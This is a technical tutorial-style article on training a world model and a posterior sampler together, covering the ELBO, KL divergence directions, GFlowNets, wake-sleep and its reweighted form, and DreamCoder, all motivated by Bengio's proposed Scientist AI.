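# Learning a world model and its posterior sampler together, without a fixed reward

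## Why a scientist AI needs a world model and a sampler, and why neither is given

A scientist AI would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without acting in the world to pursue goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed it as a safer alternative to autonomous AI agents. To answer a question, it would average the answers that follow from many theories that could account for the data, giving more weight to theories with better support. This requires a way to score theories against the data and a way to find high-scoring theories among far too many to list. In most problems of interest, neither exists beforehand, so both must be learned, and training each depends on the other.

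Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the Scientist AI in detail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, a neural network that answers questions by averaging over those theories. They want it to speed up research and to serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm. The parts have gone by different names. In an earlier blog post, *AI Scientists*, Bengio had one network draw theories and another learn from those theories how to answer questions. The 2026 design from LawZero, the non-profit he founded, consists of a Predictor and an Explainer. All three designs involve scoring theories and drawing them. In what follows, the world model, with adjustable parameters θ, is the part that scores each theory, and the sampler,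 with parameters φ, is the neural network that learns to draw theories in proportion to those scores.

### Scoring theories: a worked case

Suppose a field has given a poor harvest and there are three theories about why: a fungus, a drought, or both together.

A theory's prior is its probability before anyone looks at the data. Bengio and colleagues halve the prior for each extra bit it takes to write the theory down. "Both" is a slightly longer theory than the other two, so we give it half the prior of either one. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. A theory's score is its prior times its likelihood.

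| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus alone | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Drought alone | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The scores add up to 0.20 rather than 1, so they are unnormalised. Their sum is called the partition function, written Z. Dividing each score by Z gives the posterior, which is the probability of each theory after seeing the data.

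Now suppose someone asks whether a fungicide alone would restore next year's harvest, and the chance is 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 under the three theories respectively. Averaging these with the posterior as weights gives 0.54. Using only the most probable theory would give 0.9, and using only the theory that fits the data best ("both") would give 0.2. Bengio and colleagues' main reason for averaging is that ordinary training methods can settle on any one of several explanations that fit about equally well, and then give answers with more confidence than the evidence allows.

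Averaging over theories protects against choosing a bad one from the set, but it doesn't help when the right theory is missing. If the real problem with the field is the soil, no weighting of fungus and drought will identify it. In the thesis *Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu (2025) notes that Bayesian averages tend to predict worse than simple ensembles of models, and that one conjectured reason is that the set doesn't contain the true model.

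Z is easy to add up for three theories, but infeasible for the number of theories in a realistic problem. For example, a causal graph is a diagram of which variables directly influence which, and Deleu gives the number of possible graphs as about 10^18 for ten variables and about 10^72 for twenty. Scoring any one graph may still take little compute, but there are too many scores to add up, and without the sum we can't turn a score into a probability.

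### Paying for inference once

Comparing two theories does not require Z, because it cancels from the ratio of their posteriors. For example, we can tell that fungus alone is five times as probable as drought alone without computing Z. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the classical family of sampling methods, uses this fact. It starts from one theory, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects the change according to the ratio of the scores. When good theories form separate clusters, or modes, with only bad theories between them, a chain of small changes can take a very long time to cross the gap. The chain also has to start over for every new set of observations.

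Amortised inference moves most of the computation into training. A neural network takes the observations as input and learns, over many cases, to produce samples from the posterior. The network then uses the same parameters φ for every observation, so a new case needs only a few passes through it. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, compare this with a scientist who spends two decades in school and afterwards answers hard questions quickly. The samples, however, follow the posterior only approximately.

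Bengio and Hu's post also explains why the world model and the sampler should be separate. The rules of Go are few and short, but playing Go well takes a very large network. The world model should be compact, like the rules, because it has to be learned from limited data and a needlessly large model will overfit. The sampler is more like the player. It can be as large as the computing budget allows, since it trains on queries to the world model, which are unlimited. Bengio and Hu think large language models are unreliable partly because they combine the two in a single network. They recommend separating them and, in the long term, aiming to "learn them simultaneously".

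Learning the world model is the hard part. Go is an easy case because its rules are given, so the sampler can practise against them indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues concede that methods with an explicit model dominate where the model is given, as in games and simulations, but have generally done less well where a system has to learn it.

### The evidence lower bound, and why EM takes two steps

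What does it mean to learn a world model when the explanations are hidden? Write x for the observed data and z for a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains x. It could be the cause of a bad harvest, the parse tree of a sentence, a program, or a chain of reasoning. The world model supplies a prior p_θ(z) and a likelihood p_θ(x | z). Good parameters θ are those that make the observed data probable, so training should raise

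log p_θ(x) = log Σ_z p_θ(z) p_θ(x | z).

The sum inside the logarithm is the partition function again, one for each x. The quantity to maximise is therefore out of reach.

The standard way round goes through the sampler. Let q_φ(z | x) be the probability with which the sampler draws explanation z when it sees x. The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, is

ELBO = the average, over z drawn from q_φ(z | x), of log( p_θ(z) p_θ(x | z) / q_φ(z | x) ).

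Every term in it is computable for a sampled z. To see what it measures, replace the score p_θ(z) p_θ(x | z) with the equal product p_θ(x) p_θ(z | x), where p_θ(z | x) is the true posterior. The factor p_θ(x) does not depend on z and comes out of the average, which leaves

ELBO = log p_θ(x) − KL( q_φ(z | x) || p_θ(z | x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q || p), is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. In the harvest example, if the sampler always answers "fungus alone", the ELBO is log 0.10, about −2.30, while the true log-likelihood is log 0.20, about −1.61. The gap is log 2, about 0.69, which is the divergence between this sampler and a posterior that gives "fungus alone" a probability of one half.

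*GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) uses this identity to present expectation-maximisation (EM), the classical algorithm for learning with hidden explanations. EM alternates between two steps that raise the same bound. The E-step holds the world model's parameters θ fixed. This makes log p_θ(x) constant, so the bound can rise only if the divergence shrinks, which means bringing the sampler closer to the posterior. The M-step holds the sampler's parameters φ fixed, draws explanations from the sampler, and adjusts θ so that the world model gives those explanations higher scores. It needs neither Z nor a list of all explanations. Many neural systems instead take gradient steps on θ and φ at once.

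If the E-step is exact, the bound equals the log-likelihood, so an M-step that raises the bound must also raise the likelihood. An inexact E-step removes this guarantee. Both terms of the identity depend on θ, so an M-step can raise the bound by fitting the data better or by moving the true posterior towards what the sampler already produces, and we can't distinguish the two from the ELBO alone.

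### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the direction minimized in training determines what kind of mistakes a sampler makes. The ELBO contains the reverse direction, KL(q || p), which averages over the sampler's own draws, whereas the forward direction, KL(p || q), averages over draws from the posterior.

Many practical systems restrict the sampler to making each choice independently. In the harvest example, a sampler that decides about fungus and drought this way can no longer exactly match the posterior, which is 0.5 for "fungus alone", 0.1 for "drought alone" and 0.4 for "both". It can also produce a fourth outcome, "neither", which has a score of zero and cannot be right. Under the reverse divergence, the best such sampler includes fungus every time and drought four times in nine. It produces "fungus alone" 56% of the time, "both" 44% of the time,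 and "drought alone" never. Under the forward divergence, the best sampler includes fungus with probability 0.9 and drought with probability 0.5. It produces all three possible explanations, but "drought alone" appears only half as often as it should, and 5% of the draws are "neither".

The two divergences behave differently because the reverse divergence averages over the sampler's draws, while the forward divergence averages over the posterior. The reverse divergence becomes infinite if the sampler ever draws something impossible, but it penalizes omissions only slightly, since an explanation that is never drawn contributes nothing to the average. The forward divergence becomes infinite if the sampler misses anything the posterior allows, so minimizing it spreads the sampler out, sometimes over explanations that the posterior rules out.

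A more flexible sampler alone does not fix the first problem. Hu and colleagues point out that a sampler that draws nothing from a mode also gets no training signal from it, and tends to stay on a single mode even when the network could represent several. They call this posterior collapse, also known as mode dropping. Minimizing the forward divergence would prevent it, but estimating that divergence requires samples from the posterior, which are unavailable. Wake-sleep algorithms partly solve this with a sleep phase, in which the world model generates data together with their explanations.

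### Building a theory piece by piece

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are samplers for objects made of parts. A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds one piece at a time until it takes an "exit" action. Training aims to make the probability of ending at each finished object proportional to a reward R. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the finished objects are samples from the posterior. The tutorial by Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) uses Lego as an example. The partial objects are half-built models, and each action adds a brick. The aim is to produce all the boat-like constructions, each with probability proportional to its reward, whereas an ordinary reward-maximising method would look for the single most boat-like one.

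The network that chooses the next piece is the forward policy, P_F. The same Lego boat can be built in a huge number of brick orders, so the probability of producing it is a sum over all those orders, which again nobody can compute. To deal with this, a second policy, the backward policy P_B, starts from a finished object and gives probabilities for which piece was added last, then which came before it, and so on back to the empty start. These probabilities divide the credit for an object among the orders that produce it.

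Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned this into a loss that needs only one route at a time. Let τ be a complete construction path that ends in z. Let P_F(τ) be the product of the forward probabilities along it, P_B(τ | z) the product of the backward ones, and Z_φ a learned number that estimates the partition function. The trajectory balance loss is

L(τ) = ( log( Z_φ · P_F(τ) / ( R(z) · P_B(τ | z) ) ) )².

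If this is zero on every path, then Z_φ · P_F(τ) = R(z) · P_B(τ | z). The backward probabilities sum to one over all the paths that end in z, so summing both sides over those paths shows that Z_φ times the probability of producing z equals R(z). Summing over all z then shows that Z_φ equals the true Z, so the sampler draws each object with probability R(z)/Z, as intended. Training doesn't require computing Z by summing over all objects, because Z_φ is fitted as a parameter.

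In the harvest example, the sampler starts with no causes, adds fungus or drought, then either stops or adds the other. Two routes lead to "both", and the backward policy can split its reward of 0.08 evenly between them. The correct forward policy begins with fungus with probability 0.7, then stops with probability 5/7 or adds drought with probability 2/7. The route "fungus, then drought" gives 0.20 × 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.04 on the forward side and 0.08 × 1/2 = 0.04 on the backward side, so its loss is zero. If the sampler instead started with each cause half the time, the route "fungus, stop" would give 0.20 × 0.5 × 5/7, about 0.071, against a reward of 0.10. The loss on that route would be about 0.11, and its gradient would raise the probability of starting with fungus.

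When one sampler handles many observations x, the policies and Z_φ all take x as an input, and log Z_φ(x) estimates log p_θ(x). This estimate is useful, but it can slow training. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026), training with trajectory balance stays inefficient while the estimate of log Z is poor, and getting a good estimate is itself a serious challenge in large problems.

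Deleu proves bounds on the errors that can remain when the loss is not exactly zero. The error in log Z_φ is at most the largest mismatch on any path, where the mismatch is the logarithm inside the loss before squaring. The error in the log-probability of a given object is at most that maximum plus the largest mismatch among the paths that lead to the object. Both bounds depend on the maximum over all paths, including those that training never visits, so a low average loss on visited paths is weaker evidence that the errors are small.

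### Learning from paths that the sampler did not choose

The trajectory balance condition must hold on every path, however the path was generated. Training can therefore be off-policy, using paths that the current sampler would seldom or never take. A KL divergence, by contrast, is an average over one particular distribution, so samples from any other distribution need importance weights to correct for the mismatch, and those weights can make the gradient very noisy.

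Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, showed how much hangs on this. They proved that if the training paths come from the forward policy itself, the expected trajectory balance gradient for that policy points in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse KL divergence between distributions over paths. A GFlowNet that learns only from its own samples thus inherits the tendency to drop modes. The difference appears when the paths come from elsewhere. In one experiment the task was to sample causal graphs over five variables, with about 29,000 possible graphs, few enough to compute the true posterior. The authors measured the distance to it by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

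- trajectory balance, off-policy: 0.0005
- trajectory balance, on-policy: 0.28
- reverse KL, on-policy: 0.31
- reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights: 0.66

On a synthetic 128 × 128 grid with four peaks, methods using the forward divergence found all the peaks fastest but modelled their shapes poorly. Trajectory balance also found all four and modelled them precisely.

This does not make trajectory balance the best loss for every purpose. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) reports that training directly on KL and related divergences often converges faster than the usual GFlowNet losses. For a scientist AI, though, speed of convergence matters less than not missing a theory, and there the freedom to bring in outside paths seems to me-

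rit more weight.

The simplest way to get outside paths is to mix some random choices into the forward policy. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) lists other sources, including replay buffers, which store earlier paths for reuse, and local search by MCMC. Another option is to start from an object already known to be good and run the backward policy to find a path to it. This fits a suggestion by Bengio and colleagues to give a Scientist AI all existing human theories as candidates, so that it at least doesn't overlook any that people have already thought of.

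*Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) states that the guarantee of proportional sampling holds only if the training paths cover every valid path. Adding a little randomness at each step meets this condition in theory, because it gives every path some chance of turning up, but with 10^72 graphs, nearly all of them never will. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) still describes how fast a GFlowNet can explore diverse high-probability regions as a limit on how efficiently it learns. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain suggest where to look next, but nobody can be sure of having found every mountain without visiting every spot. They also acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of frontier AI systems.

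### Each part trains on the other's output

Up to this point the reward has stood still. For some simple classes of causal model it really does, because the score of a graph has an exact formula, and then only the sampler needs training. In general the world model is learning too, and the arrangement closes into a loop:

- The sampler's reward is p_θ(z) p_θ(x | z), which comes from the world model. An error in θ gives the sampler the wrong target.
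- The world model's gradient is an average over explanations drawn from q_φ(z | x), which come from the sampler. An error in φ gives the world model the wrong examples.

Hu and colleagues describe the reward in this setting as nonstationary because it changes with every M-step. A sampler that falls behind the changing posterior biases the next M-step and can lead to degenerate solutions. This problem is worst at the start of training, when an untrained world model sets the target for an untrained sampler.

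The Scientist AI proposal contains a version of the same loop. Theories and data usually cover only some aspects of the world, so even the likelihood of the data under one theory involves a sum over everything left unstated. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine could estimate this likelihood. They expect the resulting scores to be low for theories that require a lot of computation for inference, and they see this as partly a benefit. For large molecules, a system with limited computing power would come to rely on the approximations of chemistry because it could not work out the consequences of quantum physics. But the same effect would also lower the score of a correct theory that the network happens to handle badly.

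The harvest example shows how a sampler's error can become part of the world model. Suppose the records now cover many fields, in some of which drought alone was to blame, and suppose θ includes the prior over causes. An M-step sets each cause's prior to the share of the sampler's draws that give that cause as the explanation, averaged over all the fields. If the sampler has stopped proposing "drought alone", its new prior is zero. From then on, "drought alone" scores zero for every field, including those where it is the true explanation. The sampler's failure to propose it now matches the new posterior, so it no longer counts as an error when measured against that posterior.

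## The wake-sleep algorithm and its reweighted form

Joint training of a world model and a neural sampler goes back to 1995, when Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal published the wake-sleep algorithm. They designed it for Helmholtz machines, networks with layers of hidden units that are either on or off. The latent variable z is the state of all the hidden units, and x might be an image. The connections from the hidden units down to the image serve as the world model, and a second set running upwards serves as the sampler.

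Training alternates between two phases. The wake phase takes a real observation x, draws an explanation z from the sampler, and adjusts the world model to make that pair more probable:

wake: maximise over θ the average of log( p_θ(z) p_θ(x | z) ), with x from the data and z from q_φ(z | x).

This is the M-step of expectation-maximisation, taken one small gradient step at a time. In the sleep phase, the world model generates its own data. It draws an explanation z from its prior and then an observation x from its likelihood. The sampler receives only x and trains to recover z:

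sleep: maximise over φ the average of log q_φ(z | x), with the pair (z, x) from p_θ(z) p_θ(x | z).

The usual name for such a made-up pair is a dream.

### What a sampler can learn from dreams

If the world model from the harvest example generates 1,000 dreams, each of one field, about 400 will have fungus alone, and 100 of those will have a poor harvest. Another 400 will have drought alone, with 20 poor harvests, and 200 will have both causes, with 80 poor harvests. Of the 200 poor harvests, 50% therefore come from fungus alone, 10% from drought alone and 40% from both. These are the posterior probabilities, and a sampler that learns to predict the cause from the harvest will reproduce them without computing Z.

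The sleep phase minimises the forward divergence KL(p || q), averaged over observations x sampled from the world model. This requires samples from the posterior given x, and the z that generated each x is such a sample by construction.

The sleep phase also works with discrete explanations, because its draws come from the world model, which doesn't depend on φ, and z is the correct answer in a supervised learning problem. When a sampler trains on its own draws instead, a small change in φ either leaves a discrete explanation as it is or replaces it with a different one, so there is no useful gradient through the draw. The standard workaround, an estimator called REINFORCE, tends to be very noisy.

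Dreams also protect against mode dropping. If the sampler has stopped proposing "drought alone", that explanation will still appear in 20 of every 200 dreamed poor harvests, and the training loss will be large each time. DreamCoder relies on this protection for programs, and GFlowNet-EM relies on it for other discrete structures. But dreams include only explanations with nonzero prior probability under the world model, so they can't protect "drought alone" once its prior has reached zero.

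### Two defects

The sampler trains on dreams, which are drawn from the world model and at first are very different from real observations. An untrained model of images generates noise, so the sampler's early training is in inferring latent variables from noise. In the wake phase, the sampler infers latent variables for real images, and the world model trains on the results, however inaccurate they are.

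The other defect is that the two phases don't optimise a common objective. Maximising the ELBO would require the sampler to minimise the reverse divergence, KL(q || p), but the sleep phase minimises the forward divergence, KL(p || q). The argument for why expectation-maximisation works therefore does not apply.

Ikeda, Amari and Nakahara (1998), in *Convergence of The Wake-Sleep Algorithm*, proved that wake-sleep converges to the maximum of the likelihood for factor analysis with a single hidden factor, a simple linear model. It converges because the sampler can match the posterior exactly, so both divergences have the same minimum. If the sleep phase runs to convergence before each wake step, the procedure becomes a form of expectation-maximisation, with its usual guarantee. They also gave a nonlinear example in which the sampler cannot represent the posterior and wake-sleep does not reach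 the maximum.

The harvest example shows how that can happen. Suppose the world model is exactly right, but the sampler must sample fungus and drought independently. After a long sleep phase, it will be the best such sampler under the forward divergence, and it will draw "neither" 5% of the time. The next wake phase trains the world model on those draws and gives "neither" a score above zero, which moves a correct world model away from the truth. Deleu states that, for models in general, wake-sleep is not guaranteed to converge to a maximum of the likelihood.

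### Weighting the explanations

Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, reinterpreted the algorithm as a crude form of importance sampling. The likelihood of an observation can be written as an average over the sampler's own draws:

p_θ(x) = the average, over z drawn from q_φ(z | x), of p_θ(z) p_θ(x | z) / q_φ(z | x).

The ratio corrects for how often the sampler proposes each explanation. Their method draws K explanations z_1, …, z_K for a real observation, computes the ratio w_k for each, and divides by the total so that the normalised weights w̄_k sum to one. Both parts then use the same weights:

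- World model: move θ along Σ_k w̄_k ∇_θ log( p_θ(z_k) p_θ(x | z_k) ).
- Sampler: move φ along Σ_k w̄_k ∇_φ log q_φ(z_k | x).

The sampler's update approximates a step that reduces the forward divergence on real data, which avoids training on unrealistic dreams. Bornschein and Bengio kept the ordinary sleep phase as an option.

To work out one weighting by hand with K = 3, suppose the sampler currently gives "fungus alone" a probability of 0.6 and the other two theories 0.2 each, and draws each theory once.

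| Draw | Score | Sampler's probability | Weight | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus alone | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| Drought alone | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.60 |

The mean weight, 0.222, is an estimate of Z, which is actually 0.20. "Both" gets the largest weight because the sampler proposes it half as often as it should. If the sampler has one adjustable logit per theory, each logit's update is proportional to the theory's normalised weight minus its current probability: −0.35 for fungus, −0.05 for drought and +0.40 for both. The posterior probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so all three changes go in the right direction.

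The result depends on the draws, though. With probability 0.6³, or about 22%, all three draws will be "fungus alone". The weights are then equal, so the update makes "fungus alone" even more probable, although the sampler already proposes it too often. With K = 1, the single weight always normalises to one, whatever its score, so the sampler's update makes whatever was drawn more probable and contains no information from the world model. The world model's update with K = 1 is the wake phase of the original algorithm, which is why Bornschein and Bengio treat wake-sleep as a special case of theirs.

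The mean weight is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood p_θ(x), but normalising the weights divides by that estimate, which biases both gradients. More draws reduce this bias. According to *On importance-weighted autoencoders* (2019), the bias in the world model's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of draws. A better sampler also reduces the bias. If the sampler matched the posterior exactly, every weight would equal p_θ(x), so a single draw would give the likelihood without error.

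Bornschein and Bengio tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with K = 5 during training. The figures below are estimated negative log-likelihoods on test images, so lower is better. All the results use the same world model design, with 200 hidden units per layer. The last column replaces the sampler's layers, in which units are sampled independently, with autoregressive layers, in which each unit can depend on those sampled earlier in the same layer.

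| Hidden layers | Wake-sleep | Reweighted | Reweighted, autoregressive sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.3 | 103.1 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 106.9 | 93.4 | 91.1 |
| 3 | 101.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 |

The last column is the most relevant to joint training, because a better sampler produced a better world model with the same design. A separate test on another three-layer network compared ways of training the sampler. Training it on dreams alone gave 93.4, on weighted real data alone 92.8, and on both 91.9. Leaving the sampler untrained gave 171.4.

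### Models that branch

A theory often determines which further questions arise. In a grammar, the choice of one rule determines which rules come next, and in a program, an "if" statement determines which lines run. *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (Le, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on models with this kind of branching. A common way to handle discrete variables is to relax them, replacing a choice between two options with a blend, such as 20% of one and 80% of the other. In a branching model, a blend requires running every branch, and the number of branches can grow exponentially or even be infinite.

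Their main comparison was with the importance-weighted autoencoder. It uses the same K draws and weights, and the same update for the world model, but it trains the sampler to maximise the logarithm of the mean weight. More draws make this objective a tighter bound on the likelihood, but the signal-to-noise ratio of the sampler's updates falls in proportion to 1/√K. They ran this method with several estimators, including REINFORCE and a less noisy alternative called VIMCO. They compared it with "wake-sleep", which trains the sampler on dreams, and "wake-wake", which trains it on weighted real data. Both train the world model using K weighted draws.

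The first task was to learn the rule probabilities of a small grammar, together with a sampler that parses its sentences, with K between 2 and 20. Wake-sleep learned both parts best and improved as K rose, while VIMCO and REINFORCE did not improve. Wake-wake improved only a little, because a proposed parse tree rarely produces the given sentence, and weighting a set of bad proposals doesn't yield a good one. For the sentence "astronomers saw stars with telescopes", none of the sampled trees shown for VIMCO at K = 20 generated the right words, while the most probable ones from wake-sleep did. Runs were stopped after 100 hours because samplers sometimes got stuck producing enormous trees. On average, six of the ten runs remained for each wake-sleep variant and four for REINFORCE, so the comparison leaves out many failed runs for every method.

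Wake-wake improved steadily with more draws on images of zero, one or two digits, where a discrete variable sets the number of digits. VIMCO did best with K = 10 draws and got worse with more.

The third task was deliberately simple. The data were 20 overlapping clusters of points on a line, with known positions, and the world model had to learn only the share of points in each cluster. The true shares rise from the first cluster to the last. The world model started with shares that fall exponentially, so the later clusters had almost no weight. With K = 2, wake-sleep kept only the first ten clusters, wake-wake kept 15, and VIMCO and REINFORCE kept 18. Le and colleagues call this loss of clusters branch-pruning. It is the "drought alone" failure from the harvest example, seen here in an actual training run.

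With many draws, wake-wake recovered all the clusters, but wake-sleep still lost some, as one would expect if its dreams contain only what the world model already includes. When training started from equal shares instead, wake-sleep did better than wake-wake. The better variant therefore depends on whether poor dreams or poor proposals are the greater problem.

Reweighted wake-sleep is still used, now with language models. In *Weave of Formal Thought*, Bouayad (2026) fine-tuned StarCoder2-3B, a three-billion-parameter code model, to insert grammar symbols into the programs it writes. A parser supplies the symbols, and the latent variable is which ones to keep. Dropping a symbol shortens the sequence, so a blend of keeping and dropping makes no sense here either. The error in predicting the program text (its cross-entropy) was 11.6% lower on average over ten languages, and 14.9% lower for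 C, than with fine-tuning on that text alone. This search is much easier than finding a theory from nothing, because the parser already provides the structure.

### When the sampler learns from its own proposals

To remedy the branch-pruning that occurs with few draws, Le and colleagues took 20% of the proposals from a uniform distribution over all clusters instead of from the sampler, and corrected the weights accordingly. Wake-wake then learned well even at K = 2. But a uniform draw hits any given cluster one time in twenty, and it would hit any given causal graph far less often.

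Later work suggests that the problem has causes besides too few draws. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference*, McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024) found samplers that concentrated on too narrow a range of explanations even with K = 1,000, and mixing in other proposals did not fix this. They suspect a "circular pathology" in which the sampler proposes explanations and is then trained to make its own proposals more probable.

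To illustrate, they wrote down the quantity that the weighted update appears to minimise and evaluated it on a problem with a known Gaussian posterior. With 10,000 draws, the exact posterior scored about 1.4, while an extremely narrow distribution centred on zero scored about −4.7, where lower is better. The update does not minimise this quantity directly, since it treats the draws and weights as fixed, so this explanation for the overly narrow samplers remains a conjecture, although the narrowness itself was observed.

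Their alternative searches without the sampler. It starts with draws from the prior and brings in the likelihood gradually, at each stage discarding poor candidates and making random changes to the rest. The sampler then trains on the remaining candidates. This gave more accurate posteriors in their experiments but required running a search for each observation during training. They also took the world model as given. If it were changing, the candidates from earlier searches would go out of date.

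### Generalisation and convergence

A sampler also has to work on observations outside its training set. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) studied this in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, using variational autoencoders, which train the world model and the sampler on the ELBO. Performance on MNIST test images got worse as training went on. When they kept the world model fixed and refitted only the sampler to those images, most of the deterioration disappeared, so most of the overfitting was in the sampler.

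Dreams should help with this, since the world model can generate an unlimited number of them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues drew the "real" data from a trained model, so the world model was perfect by construction. A sampler trained on dreams then did better on new data than one trained on a fixed set of 10,000 examples. Minimising the reverse divergence on the dreams gave a still better ELBO. With an imperfect world model, dreams alone could make the sampler worse, but an even mixture of dreams and real data worked well. Bornschein and Bengio had also got their best results by combining the two sources.

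McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025), in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, proved that gradient descent on the sleep objective can get arbitrarily close to the best possible sampler, whereas training on the ELBO is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum. The proof assumes that the sampler's network outputs the parameters of an exponential-family distribution, such as a Gaussian. The forward divergence is strictly convex in the distribution's natural parameters, so there is at most one best function from observations to parameters. The objective is not convex in the network's weights, so gradient descent could still miss this optimum. But a very wide network with one hidden layer trains almost as if its outputs were linear in the weights, and gradient descent then approaches the optimum.

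The paper's experiments suggest that ordinary networks behave similarly. In one experiment, the sampler had to locate five cluster centres and list them in the right order. Every order explains the points equally well, so only the prior identifies the right one. Training on dreams gave the correct order in all 100 runs, compared with two or three when training on the ELBO.

The theorem has limits that matter for joint training. The best Gaussian can still be a poor match for a posterior with several peaks. The proof does not cover the weighted updates on real data, because their gradients are biased. Most importantly, the theorem holds the world model fixed, so it would not have prevented branch-pruning, where the wake-sleep sampler already closely matched the posterior of a world model that had lost half of its clusters.

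## DreamCoder: learning a programming language and a program guesser together

In DreamCoder, the explanations are short computer programs, which resemble theories more closely than hidden units or cluster labels do. The system also learns the programming language it writes them in. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) gave it sets of small tasks, such as sorting lists or copying drawings, with only a few examples of each. For sorting, an example is a jumbled list paired with the same list in order.

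The world model is a library of routines, each with a weight. The library and weights make up θ and give every program a prior probability, which is highest for short programs made from heavily weighted routines. The likelihood comes from running the program. For most tasks, it is 1 if the program gets every example right and 0 otherwise. A recognition network with parameters φ takes the place of the sampler. It takes in a task's examples and predicts which routines the solution will use.

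### One cycle of learning

While awake, DreamCoder tries to solve a random batch of tasks. The network runs once per task and outputs the probability of each routine appearing as an argument of each other routine. DreamCoder then runs whole programs on the task's examples, from most to least probable, until time runs out. For each task, it keeps the highest-scoring working programs, up to five.

Sleep has two parts. The first compresses the programs found so far by changing the library to minimise the total length of the library's routines and the solutions written with them, where a solution's length is the negative logarithm of its prior. This is an M-step, except that it changes the language as well as the weights.

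Useful routines can be hard to spot. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number have little code in common if each implements its own recursion. But each program can be rewritten in about 10^14 ways, and some of these rewritings expose a shared piece of code equivalent to "map", a standard routine that applies an operation to every item in a list. Ellis and colleagues devised a graph that represents all these rewritings with about a million nodes and takes minutes to compute.

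The second part of sleep trains the network on solved tasks and on dreams. To make a dream, DreamCoder assembles a random program from the library and runs it to produce a task. It then trains the network to predict the most probable program that solves the task, so that later searches waste less time on different ways of writing the same thing. Ordinary wake-sleep would instead train the network to recover the program that produced the task. In one test on simple sums, DreamCoder's method reduced the share of sampled programs that added zero from 31.9% to 2.5%.

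This choice is a drawback for a scientist AI, which needs samples from the whole posterior to average over theories. The network learns to find one good program per task, and the five stored programs preserve only a few alternatives.

### How a new routine changes the prior

Suppose a language has 16 symbols, all equally probable at every position. The program (1 + 1) × (5 + 5) uses seven symbols, so its prior probability is 16⁻⁷, or about one in 268 million. Now add a routine called "double", which adds a number to itself. The program becomes double(1) × double(5), which uses five symbols from a set of 17. Its prior probability rises to 17⁻⁵, or about one in 1.4 million, which is 189 times as high. A search that tries programs in order of prior probability will reach it within about 1.4 million attempts, because no more than that many programs can be at least as probable.

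The routine must also save more bits in programs than its definition adds to the library. If each of the three symbols in its definition (+, x and x) takes 4 bits, "double" adds 12 bits to the library. It shortens the program above by 7.6 bits, so it is worth adding for two such programs but not for one. Programs that don't use it become less probable, because it takes a share of the probability at every position. A seven-symbol program without "double" loses about a third of its prior probability.

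In DreamCoder, new routines build on earlier ones. On list tasks, it first learned to filter a list, then to find the largest element, then the nth largest, and finally to sort by taking the nth largest for each n in turn. With the learned library, the sorting program needs five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. In the original language, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

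### What DreamCoder solved

The main evaluation covered list processing, text editing, line drawings, block towers, text patterns and curve fitting. In each domain, DreamCoder solved at least as many new tasks as the best alternative. The evidence that the library and the recognition network help each other is clearest for drawings and towers. When either library learning or the network was removed, the system never solved more than 60% of the new tasks in these two domains, but with both it solved nearly all. Runs with deeper libraries, in which routines call other learned routines, tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). Runs with the network also built deeper libraries.

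An earlier, longer version of *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) gave more detail on text editing. Before learning, the system solved 3.7% of 108 competition problems within ten minutes each. After learning, it solved 79.6%, and the average search time fell from 235 to 40 seconds. With an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best competitor, which solved 82.4% and had a hand-made library for each problem.

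The experiment closest to science used 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from exam crib sheets. The researchers generated numbers from each equation, and DreamCoder had to find the equation, starting from arithmetic and general list routines. In the best of five runs, it solved 56 of the 60. It built routines for vector sums and inner products, and then a template for inverse-square laws, which it used for Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. It averaged 84.3% across the runs, not far above the 81.1% of its predecessor, EC², which uses a simpler way to find routines. The data were also much cleaner than most scientific data because they were generated from known equations.

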